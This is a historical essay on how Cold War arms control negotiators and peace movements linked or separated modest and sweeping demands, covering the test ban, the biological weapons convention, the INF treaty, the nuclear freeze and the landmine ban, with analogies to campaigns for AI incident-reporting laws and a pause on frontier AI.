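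### Separate talks, 1958–60

Stassen used the same report to urge a change of policy, in which the United States would offer several measures separately, starting with a two-year halt to testing under inspection. The halt would begin in September 1958, after the next American test series. Strauss objected that this was a retreat from the August package, and Eisenhower decided in January 1958 that it was not the time for new proposals. Stassen left the government the following month.

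Events soon made the package harder to defend. At the end of March the Soviet Union, which had just completed a major series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited others to do the same. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten on ships could police a ban. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed this conclusion and proposed negotiations on a test ban alone.

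The Atomic Energy Commission had suggested a smaller step, in which each side would either limit the radioactive fallout from its tests or stop all fallout beyond its test sites and continue testing underground. A State Department memorandum of 1958 advised against the idea, partly because it would look like a retreat from earlier Western proposals to suspend all tests. The underground version was close to the treaty that the three nuclear powers signed five years later. The earlier proposals had made it awkward for American diplomats to ask for less, a drawback of large demands that advocates of the contrast effect rarely mention. This awkwardness delayed the smaller offer by less than a year, since the West proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959.

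British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan also questioned whether an immediate American offer would get the most for the West out of the experts' conference, in a letter reproduced in *Telegram Dulte 4 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* (Dulles, 1958). He denied that he was merely protecting the British weapons programme.

Eisenhower still partly tied a test ban to other arms control. He offered to suspend tests one year at a time, provided that inspection was working and the parties made progress on other arms control measures. When the test ban conference opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, the American delegates had to turn the second condition into a treaty article, and struggled to do it.

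The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation With President Eisenhower* describes the January 1959 meeting that settled the matter. Dulles reported that the condition left the United States open to the charge of dragging in unrelated issues. He expected the Soviet Union to cite it as the reason for breaking off the talks, when the real disagreement was over inspection. The secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, admitted that his department had "always been reluctant to stop testing". He called dropping the condition a further "chipping away" at America's military position and wanted something in return, but said he cared more about how inspection would work.

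Eisenhower sided with Dulles. He did not believe the Soviet Union meant to let the system work, and agreed that if the talks had to fail, he would rather they failed over inspection. He also recalled that two years earlier he had wanted to press for a test ban, partly for its propaganda value, but had given in to resistance from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials' reasons for supporting the link therefore varied, and included strategy, bargaining and a wish to keep testing.

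The Western delegations dropped the condition on 19 January 1959. By August 1960 the negotiators had agreed that a treaty should ban all tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, along with underground tests that registered above 4.75 on the seismic scale. They had also agreed that the inspection system should be running within six years. They still disagreed about who would sit on the control commission and how many times a year inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three visits and the West wanted twenty.

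New American data had made that dispute worse. The data suggested that the experts' network would identify 20-kiloton underground explosions only about as well as the experts had expected it to identify 5-kiloton ones. Soviet negotiators suspected the motives behind the new figures, and Dulles admitted that Americans would have objected strongly if the Soviet Union had revised its estimates in the same way.

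Cutting the link to general disarmament forced both sides to argue about inspection, the issue that actually divided them, though it did not produce a treaty in these years. Similarly, if an incident reporting proposal had no ban attached, a legislator who opposed it would have to explain what is wrong with incident reporting itself.

### Tying the knot again, 1961–62

In June 1961 the Soviet Union again tied a test ban to general disarmament. Nikita Khrushchev told President John F. Kennedy in Vienna that, without general disarmament, international inspection of a test ban would amount to espionage. On 12 June his delegates in Geneva gave the West a choice between accepting the Soviet terms for a test ban and merging the negotiations into talks on general and complete disarmament.

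Tying a test ban to general disarmament looks more like a way of blocking the ban than of achieving disarmament. Khrushchev had told the journalist Walter Lippmann in April that agreement was unlikely, and on 1 September the Soviet Union broke the three-year pause in testing. Two days later the United States and Britain offered a ban on atmospheric tests that needed no international inspectors. The Soviet government refused because it would still have allowed underground tests.

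In the same month the two governments agreed, on paper, to general disarmament. John McCloy for the United States and Zorin for the Soviet Union issued a joint statement of principles for disarmament in stages under strict control. In it they encouraged early agreement on individual measures, as long as these would "facilitate and form part of" the total programme. This was close to a staged demand that the governments made of themselves. The two sides could not agree on whether inspectors might check the forces a country kept as well as those it gave up, and no disarmament treaty followed.

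The Americans also tried linking a test ban to wider disarmament before the test ban conference adjourned in January 1962. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, Dean Rusk (1962), Kennedy's secretary of state, told the American mission to NATO that the separate talks had come to seem fruitless. "We therefore tried tactic" of offering to explore how a test ban related to other disarmament measures, he wrote. When the Soviet side rejected this as well, he considered a recess the only sensible course. He gave no sign in the telegram of expecting the wider agenda to make a test ban achievable. In under eight months, each side had proposed a link that the other refused, while neither expected a treaty.

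### The treaty of 1963 and its price

In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties. One banned all nuclear tests and required international inspection. The other banned tests everywhere except underground and left each country to monitor the others with its own instruments. Soviet negotiators rejected both and proposed the narrower ban with an uninspected pause in underground tests, which the West would no longer trust. They seemed to have dropped the condition about general disarmament.

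Negotiators also came closer to agreeing on a full ban than they ever had. That December, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy asked for eight to ten. By April 1963 the West had lowered its request to seven, but neither side would go further.

On 2 July Khrushchev dropped his demand for a pause in underground tests but added a request for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc's Warsaw Pact. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July. After the first day the Soviet negotiators put less emphasis on the non-aggression pact, and they settled for a promise that the three governments would consult their allies about it. The three governments initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. NATO and the Warsaw Pact never concluded the non-aggression pact.

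Clemens and Griffiths count four earlier occasions, from April 1959 to August 1962, when the West offered a ban that left underground testing free. The West had therefore first offered the separate, limited measure over four years before the Soviet Union accepted it. They also point out that Moscow proposed a two- or three-year pause in testing in 1957, which the West refused because of its package. The West was prepared to accept a pause of that length only in 1960 and early 1961, and by then the Soviet Union wanted four or five years. Linking the pause to the package used up a period in which both governments might have agreed.

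The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three powers that signed it, but decoupling also had drawbacks. The signatories declared in the preamble that they sought to end all test explosions "for all time", but they moved their tests underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government run a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests after 1963 than before. With less fallout in the air, public protest also subsided. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

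Supporters of a full test ban could argue that they gave up too early in 1963, when the two sides were only about four inspections a year apart. That may underestimate the difficulty, because the negotiators had not settled how an inspection would work, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents already thought seven inspections too few. Still, nobody can show that another year of talks would have failed. Supporters then waited thirty-three years for a full test-ban treaty, and a campaigner who wants AI development to stop would have reason to fear the same delay after a modest law.

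### Biological weapons without chemical ones

Diplomats had treated chemical and biological weapons together since the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of both in war but let countries keep them. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate convention on biological weapons. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale and several still relied on them to deter attack, so a ban would need thorough inspection. Biological weapons were slow and hard to control, which made them less useful to armies, so Britain thought governments might give them up sooner.

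The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty to cover both biological and chemical weapons. So did Sweden and many countries outside the two blocs, which feared that a separate biological treaty would weaken the Geneva Protocol and remove the pressure for a chemical ban. Their concern seems sincere, and the chemical ban did take a long time to come. The Soviet position may also have been partly propaganda, since the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and a joint ban would have embarrassed it.

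President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and endorsed the British approach, but kept the American chemical stockpile. The talks remained stuck until March 1971, when the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The superpowers produced matching drafts by August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

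Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention was a concession to governments that had wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. It committed every party to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years later, after the Cold War had ended and Iraq had used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population.

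It is hard to say how much of that delay came from the separation. Chemical weapons needed intrusive inspection, which the Soviet Union resisted until the late 1980s, so a joint treaty might have left the world without either ban for two decades. To get the biological convention quickly, its supporters also accepted a treaty with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing. Modest AI laws could likewise be easy to agree on but ineffective if they require companies to report incidents and nobody checks the reports.

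### From the zero option to a missile treaty

In December 1979 NATO decided both to deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, in answer to the Soviet SS-20, and to offer in the meantime to negotiate limits on such weapons. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its missiles of the same kind.

Critics of this "zero option" suspected that its supporters in the Pentagon had chosen it because Moscow would refuse. Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state at the time, later wrote that it was absurd to expect the Soviet Union to scrap missiles it had already paid for in exchange for the United States not deploying missiles that did not yet exist. Soviet negotiators rejected the proposal and walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived.

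When talks resumed in 1985, the two governments agreed to consider three subjects in relation to one another: intermediate-range missiles, long-range nuclear weapons, and defence and space. Defence and space meant Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to limit it to laboratory research. At times he suggested a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe, but he did not hold to that position.

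At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev again tied the issues together. Over two days he and Reagan agreed in outline to halve their long-range weapons, remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 such warheads each elsewhere. They even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev would accept none of it unless Reagan confined the US missile defence programme to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without signing anything.

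Gorbachev hoped that by offering the cuts only as a package with limits on missile defence, he could get Reagan to accept those limits, and that West Europeans who wanted the missiles gone would press Reagan to do so. This failed because Reagan valued his missile defence programme more than everything else in the package. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued at a Moscow conference in February 1987 that the Soviet Union should abandon the package.

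On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the other arms control issues and proposed signing an agreement on them without delay. The negotiators still had to deal with missiles in Soviet Asia, shorter-range weapons and West German missiles with American warheads. They finished in just over nine months, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991.

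In this case, separating the issues did not sacrifice the rest of the agenda. In 1989, Soviet negotiators stopped making a treaty on long-range weapons depend on a missile defence deal, and the two presidents signed the treaty in 1991. Gorbachev never got the limits on missile defence that he had treated as essential at Reykjavik, but they came to matter less to him as the programme shrank for technical and budgetary reasons.

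The treaty also gives some support to the case for sweeping demands. It abolished a whole class of missiles, much as Reagan had proposed when most diplomats thought the idea unrealistic. A government that had first proposed a modest ceiling might have ended up with one. But Reagan's demand for zero covered only one type of weapon and did not depend on wider disarmament. An ambitious demand on one narrow subject is quite different from asking for a reporting law and a worldwide ban together.

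### A disarmament promise that did not block a treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main exception to this pattern, in which packages failed until someone separated their parts. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspection. The first American and Soviet drafts had no article on disarmament, but other governments, including Mexico's, insisted on one because they did not want to accept a permanent limit while five countries kept their bombs.

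Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The treaty therefore combines a limited duty with the most sweeping aim in arms control, yet it entered into force in 1970 and nearly every country has joined.

Article VI sets no date for disarmament, and the ban on acquiring weapons does not lapse if disarmament fails, so the treaty was closer to a shared platform than to the inseparable package of 1957. The nuclear powers could sign because the promise required little of them at the time. Other governments could tell their publics that they had obtained something in return, although India thought the bargain too unequal and refused to sign.

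The same looseness left the larger aim with little force. Governments never began serious negotiations on general disarmament under Article VI, and disputes over the article have soured many of the treaty's review conferences. Still, the article has given countries without the bomb some leverage. When the parties had to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty, these countries agreed to make it permanent alongside a programme that called for a comprehensive test ban by 1996. The text of the test ban was ready in September 1996.

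The Pro-Human AI Declaration similarly ties modest demands to sweeping ones. Article VI suggests that such a text can attract wide support without blocking the modest demands, but that the sweeping ones may go unmet for decades.

### Better relations as a rival explanation

Growing trust between leaders may lead them to drop their conditions and also to sign treaties, in which case decoupling deserves little of the credit for the treaties. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, considered how Soviet arms control policy was related to détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, and concluded that nobody could be certain. Fear of nuclear war encouraged both, and each encouraged the other.

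The cases do allow a rough check, because relations and links did not always change together.

| Period | East–West relations | The link | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–November 1955 | Warm around the Geneva summit | Test ban part of a comprehensive plan | No agreement |
| January 1959–August 1960 | Crisis over Berlin, a thaw, then a failed summit | Dropped by the West | Much of a draft, no treaty |
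| June 1961–January 1962 | Crisis over Berlin, tests resumed | Restored by each side in turn | Talks adjourned |
| July 1963 | Recovering after the Cuban missile crisis | Dropped by the Soviet Union | Treaty |
| October 1986 | Improving | Missiles in Europe tied to space defences | No agreement |
| February–December 1987 | Improving | Dropped by the Soviet Union | Treaty |

Good relations were not enough to produce an agreement in 1955 or at Reykjavik. The months after Reykjavik are the best comparison because the same two leaders were discussing the same missiles. Relations did not obviously improve that winter. The United States exceeded the limits of an earlier arms agreement in November, and the Soviet Union ended a long pause in nuclear testing two days before Gorbachev dropped his demand that the missiles be settled together with other issues. That change in the Soviet offer explains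 the timing of the treaty better than any change in relations.

Small agreements were also possible when negotiations were hostile. In the spring of 1963, Soviet delegates in Geneva were attacking Western defence plans and calling the test ban debate a waste of time. In the same weeks, they accepted a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament". The two governments signed that agreement on 20 June, before the test ban talks in Moscow began.

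In 1959 and 1960, by contrast, decoupling did not lead to a treaty. Eisenhower had little faith in one and dropped his condition mainly so that the Soviet Union could not blame the link when the talks broke down. Khrushchev in 1963 and Gorbachev in 1987 seem to have dropped theirs because they wanted an agreement. Since a leader's decision to decouple partly reflects that wish, the two treaties make decoupling look more effective than it is on its own.

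There are also few such cases, and historians remember treaties better than talks that led nowhere. At most, the cases suggest that a conditional package can block a measure both sides would otherwise accept, and that removing the condition helps only when both sides would accept the measure on its own.

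## Peace movements that paired first steps with larger aims

Citizens campaigned for many of the measures that Cold War diplomats linked and separated in negotiations. They took no part in the talks, but they could choose what to ask for, how to describe it, and what to do when governments granted only part of it.

The University of Notre Dame (2025) credits protest and organised advocacy with most of the progress in limiting nuclear arms. Its examples are the atomic scientists of the 1940s, the movement against atmospheric testing and the disarmament campaigns of the 1980s. As with arms control talks, historians mostly remember the campaigns that got results, so counting the wins for each way of combining demands would be misleading. The famous movements also differed in size, country, leadership and luck, not only in their demands. In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer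 argues that outside events, such as a new weapon or the collapse of arms talks, explain more of a movement's growth than its claims and tactics do.

### The atomic scientists

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb formed a federation in late 1945 to influence what governments did with it. They wanted civilians rather than the army to control atomic energy in the United States, and an international authority to control it everywhere. Their 1946 book on the subject was called *One World or None*. The two demands shared a platform, but Congress could take atomic research away from the army without waiting for a treaty. Many of the scientists also thought civilian control would make a treaty easier, because other countries were unlikely to trust an offer from a government whose generals ran the programme.

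In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run a new atomic agency and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists lobbied against it in Washington and gave public talks around the country. In a 1946 interview that Meyer quotes, Albert Einstein said, "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy." Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. Five civilian commissioners took over from the army the following January.

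McMahon had to compromise because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened the case for secrecy. Congress gave the armed forces a liaison committee and allowed the death penalty for some atomic espionage. It also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective international safeguards were in place. A small form of cooperation had to wait for international control, and talks on international control broke down in 1949. Congress loosened the rule in 1954, though no system of international control had been agreed.

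Little evidence suggests that the scientists' call for international control hurt their campaign for the McMahon bill. International control was official American policy in 1946, so the bill's opponents could not easily portray its supporters as extremists for wanting it. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence lack this protection because a ban is not official American policy.

Civilian control did little to restrain the arms race. CounterPunch, in a polemical history of disarmament, reports that American war plans called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities in 1947 and 220 on 104 cities in 1949. The civilian commission was making those bombs. Public concern lasted only a few years. According to Meyer, it faded when fear of the Soviet Union outgrew fear of nuclear war. If he is right, the movement would probably have shrunk even if Congress had rejected the McMahon bill.

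### SANE and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament

Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests revived the movement. In March 1954, an American test at Bikini Atoll spread radioactive debris across part of the Pacific. The next month, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if limits on making and storing the weapons had to wait.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, introduced itself to Americans in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement headed "We Are Facing a Danger Unlike Any Danger That Has Ever Existed". In it, SANE made the limited request that all countries stop testing nuclear weapons at once. SANE also supported wider disarmament, and many members saw a test ban as the first step, but the group became known for the ban.

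SANE's partner, the Committee for Non-Violent Action, used more dramatic direct action. In 1958 one of its members, Albert Bigelow, tried to sail into the Pacific testing area. According to Meyer, the two groups agreed to specialise, partly to avoid competing with each other and partly because their leaders hoped it would make both more effective. They divided the work by tactics more than by demands.

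SANE was attacked despite its moderation. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of harbouring communists. SANE responded by excluding them and lost members as a result.

In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in early 1958 by taking over the office, funds and some of the staff of a group that had campaigned only against nuclear tests. In its first policy statement, CND called for a British initiative to stop the arms race, "if need be by unilateral action by Great Britain". Many supporters wanted a firmer position, and CND was soon asking Britain to give up its bomb whatever other countries did. It still called for an end to testing as well, but the more sweeping demand got most of the attention.

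CND nearly won over one of Britain's two main parties. The Labour Party conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960, but the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, refused to accept the vote and reversed it a year later. Britain kept its bomb, but in 1963 the Conservative government, which CND had opposed for five years, signed the test ban treaty.

SANE and its British counterpart both wanted the test ban and both got it, so the ban does not show that SANE won because it asked for less. Giving up nuclear weapons also meant something different in each country, since Britain had a small arsenal and an American ally, while the United States was one of the two sides in the nuclear balance. British campaigners therefore had some hope of persuading a major party to support unilateral disarmament, and American campaigners did not.

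#### Did protest move governments?

The recollections of American officials give some support to the view that protest helped bring about the test ban. In interviews collected by ADST, an oral history project for American diplomats, Alexander Akalovsky recalled pressure in 1958 to stop at least atmospheric tests, and "big demonstrations, especially in England". Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave SANE, the chemist Linus Pauling and the group Women Strike for Peace more credit for Kennedy's decision to pursue a ban than he gave the government's own arms control experts. The historian Lawrence Wittner made a similar case at the Wilson Center. A former editor of the US government's diplomatic records and a retired arms negotiator broadly agreed with him but disputed some points.

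James Goodby, who helped draft the treaty, instead credited the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, whom he described to ADST as "the unsung hero of the whole test ban". Kennedy had little interest in arms control at first but listened to Macmillan, so Goodby passed his own ideas to the British embassy, which relayed them through London to the White House. Goodby also saw a good deal of truth in the usual view that the Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev into wanting an agreement.

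The protests may partly explain Macmillan's persistence. Britain had the larger demonstrations, and a test ban let him offer voters something short of what CND wanted. If that was part of his reasoning, CND's sweeping demand helped the modest one through a radical flank effect. But Goodby doesn't mention the demonstrators as a reason for Macmillan's persistence, and CND was past its peak by the summer of 1963.

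#### After the treaty

The movement shrank quickly after the three governments signed the treaty. CounterPunch calls the treaty "a great betrayal of the peace movement", because it replaced the comprehensive ban that campaigners expected to be the first step toward general disarmament. Many of those who stayed active turned to the Vietnam War.

Meyer argues that people stop mobilising when institutions appear able to manage the problem, not simply when activists get tired. Even if the problem remains unsolved, further protest then seems less urgent, so a government that responds to a movement makes it harder for organisers to sustain it. In Britain the treaty can explain only part of the decline, since CND had already lost the Labour Party's support. In the United States the escalation in Vietnam came so soon afterwards that nobody can say how many activists would otherwise have stayed in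 the movement.

The treaty probably weakened support for disarmament partly because it removed the most visible danger. Parents had worried about radioactive strontium in their children's milk, and that worry largely ended when the tests went underground, although the number of warheads kept rising. An AI law that removed the most visible harms could weaken support for a ban in the same way. An incident-reporting law might not, because it would regularly bring new incidents to the public's attention.

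### The nuclear freeze

The movement grew again at the end of the 1970s. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) recounts that this followed the US Senate's refusal to ratify SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Meyer sees a pattern in which experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help, so large demands often become popular when modest ones have just failed.

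Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which she and three peace organisations published in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It described the freeze as an "essential, verifiable first step toward lessening the risk of nuclear war" and reducing the arsenals. The demand was therefore staged, but even its first step was sweeping, since it would have halted a whole line of weapons development. The freeze resembles a pause on frontier AI much more than an incident-reporting law.

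Forsberg had simplified the demand before publishing it. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports that in mid-1979 she suggested two aims, a freeze and an end to military intervention abroad, but had dropped the second by the time she addressed a large meeting of peace groups that December. Those groups were already asking the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons on its own, and she told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". Including the Soviet Union made the demand more popular but harder to fulfil, because it now needed Soviet consent. Campaigners who ask for a worldwide AI pause instead of a national one make the same trade-off.

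The nuclear freeze campaign planned to win over peace groups, then other large organisations, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. It put its headquarters in St. Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast peace group. Supporters in western Massachusetts turned to electoral politics earlier than planned, putting a freeze measure on the ballot in November 1980 and winning in 59 of 62 towns.

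By 1982 the freeze was a national cause. In March, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered it voted in favour. On 12 June nearly a million people marched in New York. That autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, puts the votes in favour at more than 11 million. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

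Some freeze supporters added a demand about where the money should go. The theme of the New York march was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". Michigan's ballot measure also called for moving the savings to civilian uses, and New Jersey's listed both human needs and tax cuts. Both measures passed, as did plainer versions elsewhere, so the additions at least did not cause them to fail.

#### Attacks on the larger aim

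Opponents of the nuclear freeze used the words "first step" against it. The day after the November referendums, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that some influential church leaders supported the freeze as a step to total nuclear disarmament, and that their moral objection to deterrence would require the United States to disarm alone. It admitted in a footnote that most supporters did not necessarily want total disarmament, but said many of the campaign's leaders clearly did. President Reagan told veterans that the freeze was the work of some "who want the weakening of America" and that they were manipulating honest people. He later claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate it, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the movement.

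Little of this opposition was backlash in the strict sense, because the freeze would have stopped weapons that the Reagan administration was determined to build. Officials would have fought it even if campaigners had never mentioned disarmament. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other departments to campaign against the freeze. Another official, David Gergen, recalled that many colleagues saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program".

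The attacks also did not measurably reduce public support for the freeze, which was the same in 1983 polls as in 1982. Republican support for the Green New Deal, by contrast, fell within months. The Heritage Foundation more convincingly questioned what support for the freeze meant, pointing out that a ballot allowed only yes or no and that older surveys showed Americans opposed any agreement that would leave their country behind or rely on Soviet honesty.

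The 1984 election suggests that many voters supported the freeze but did not base their vote on it. The Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform, but Reagan won 59% of the vote. If 72% of voters still favoured a freeze, at least 31% of voters must have favoured it and voted for Reagan anyway, more than half of his supporters.

#### What Congress did to the text

The freeze movement's leaders had meant to stay out of national politics for longer, but in 1982 members of Congress introduced their own freeze resolutions, each with a different version of the demand. Cortright argues that activists could not let politicians speak for the issue without them.

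| Text | When the freeze would begin | What it was linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's Call, April 1980 | As soon as both countries adopted it | Reductions, at some later stage |
| Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, Senate, March 1982 | The two countries would decide "when and how" | Reductions to follow |
| Zablocki–Bingham resolution, House, June 1982 | The same | Reductions to follow, and approval of SALT II |
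| Substitute adopted by the House, August 1982 | After both countries had cut their forces sharply to equal levels | Reductions first |
| House resolution, May 1983 | An "immediate" freeze as the aim of talks, which would still decide when and how | The freeze would lapse unless reductions followed |

The August substitute, which won 204 to 202, kept the word "freeze" but reversed the order of the steps. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that Reagan had endorsed a similar proposal. A member of Congress could therefore vote with the president and still tell constituents she supported a freeze.

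Democrats gained 26 House seats that November, and the sponsors tried again with a resolution that no longer asked for approval of SALT II. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* reports that the House debated it for 42 hours over six days. Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reports that a March amendment that would have let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own reductions failed by only six votes.

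Reagan's supporters then persuaded the House, by 221 votes to 203, to require that reductions follow the freeze within a "reasonable specified period" set by the negotiators. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that both sides understood this to mean the freeze would end if the reductions did not come in time. The resolution passed on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149.

Opponents used the amendment to make the movement's first step, a freeze, depend on its larger aim, arms reductions. This turned a staged demand into something close to a conditional package. Forsberg had wanted the freeze to last while governments negotiated reductions. Under the amendment, if the two governments had frozen their arsenals in 1984 and given themselves until 1986 to agree on cuts, either could have ended the freeze in 1986 by refusing to agree to any.

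The House also added exemptions to the resolution, which was not binding in any case. Under the text summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), the United States could keep modernising and deploying nuclear weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, it could replace old weapons one for one with new ones of the same type.

Both sides claimed to have won. The House Republican leader, Bob Michel, declared that "the pure 'freeze' has lost", while the sponsors said they had kept its central principle. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the amendment on reductions but called the rest of the resolution ambiguous and inconsistent. Three weeks later the House backed a presidential commission's recommendations, which included deploying the MX, a major new nuclear missile. Some members who had voted for the freeze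 also voted for these recommendations. The Republican-majority Senate defeated the freeze later that year.

In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) uses the freeze to explain how American political institutions cope with dissident movements. He traces the process to James Madison's constitutional design, which gives dissidents many ways into politics but makes it hard for them to change policy. The freeze fits this pattern well, since its supporters won hearings, sponsors, a long debate and a House majority, but had to accept vaguer wording for each. Congress could not have imposed a freeze on the Soviet Union even by passing Forsberg's exact text, however, so through the weaker wording the movement lost a clear symbol more than an actual halt.

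#### The return to arms talks

Wittner judges the freeze campaign much more favourably. He argues that by the early 1990s it had achieved its aims, with help from disarmament groups at home and abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had reduced their arsenals. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argued, in a 1998 book, that public protest had pushed American governments towards arms control talks.

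Reagan's words changed first. In April 1982, weeks after Senators Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed cutting both sides' ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. The following year he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. That remark is fairly direct evidence that political pressure affected what he was willing to offer.

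It is weaker evidence about the treaties, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed nothing important until after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Wittner answers that the movement influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him as saying that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar organisations. Gorbachev met many Western activists and had reason to flatter them, but he also halted Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, as they had urged. He might have wanted cuts without their influence, though, because military spending heavily burdened the Soviet economy.

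Meyer points out that officials rarely admit protesters influenced them, so McFarlane's and Gergen's recollections deserve some weight. They show that the White House feared the freeze in 1982 and 1983, but not that the freeze produced the missile treaty of 1987. Meyer credits the movement with pushing Reagan back to arms control, and thinks this gave Gorbachev room for reform. In the short essay *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012), he calls the result "both less and more" than most activists had imagined. Much of his disagreement with Wittner is about whether a movement has succeeded when its demand fails and something larger happens later.

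When Reagan offered the zero option for missiles in Europe in 1981, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the European peace activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners. History News Network describes the offer as an attempt to undermine the movement by adopting its position. Despite the movement's success, Cortright found German Greens glum at a meeting about the 1987 missile treaty, because they had failed to stop the missiles from arriving in the first place.

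Reagan's embrace of abolition also hurt the freeze. The Foreign Policy Association observes that the movement lost momentum when he took up nuclear disarmament, and that people lost sight of the freeze itself. Together with the House amendment, this suggests that staged demands carry a risk other than backlash, because opponents can avoid the first step by praising the final aim. An AI company that dislikes a national pause could similarly say it would support a worldwide one, and some people in the industry already take that position on the Sanders–Casar bill.

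Media coverage of the freeze movement fell sharply after 1983 and organisers had trouble drawing large crowds, though most Americans still told pollsters that they agreed with them. Henry Maar, a historian of the movement, thinks the 1984 election did it "irreparable damage". Cortright disagrees, because activists went on to help restrict funding for the MX missile and later persuaded Congress to stop paying for nuclear tests, which halted American testing in 1992, ten years after the New York march. The campaigners won that cut-off by asking only for an end to testing, which had been one part of the freeze.

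### Bans that the largest powers did not join

The campaign against landmines had more success by refusing a modest measure. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They asked for "an international ban on the use, production, stockpiling, and sale" of antipersonnel mines, and for money to clear mines already in the ground. This was a shared platform, because governments could pay for clearance without accepting a ban.

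In May 1996, governments revising a United Nations protocol agreed only to restrict landmines. Mines would have to be detectable, and those scattered from a distance would have to destroy or deactivate themselves. Countries could delay complying with some of these rules for up to nine years. The campaign dismissed the protocol as far too weak and kept calling for a total ban.

The campaign to ban landmines found an alternative to the protocol talks, which worked by consensus and so let any large military power hold them back. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. During the final negotiations the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did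 not.

The treaty has nevertheless changed what armies do. Many of the countries that joined had owned or used mines, and they have since destroyed more than 50 million. Open trade in the weapons has almost stopped, and the United States has hardly used them since 1991. The weak protocol also survived, and the United States, Russia and China all belong to it, so the powers that refused the ban still accept some limits. In this case, the campaign did not lose the modest demand by holding out for the sweeping one, because governments had already agreed to the modest limits.

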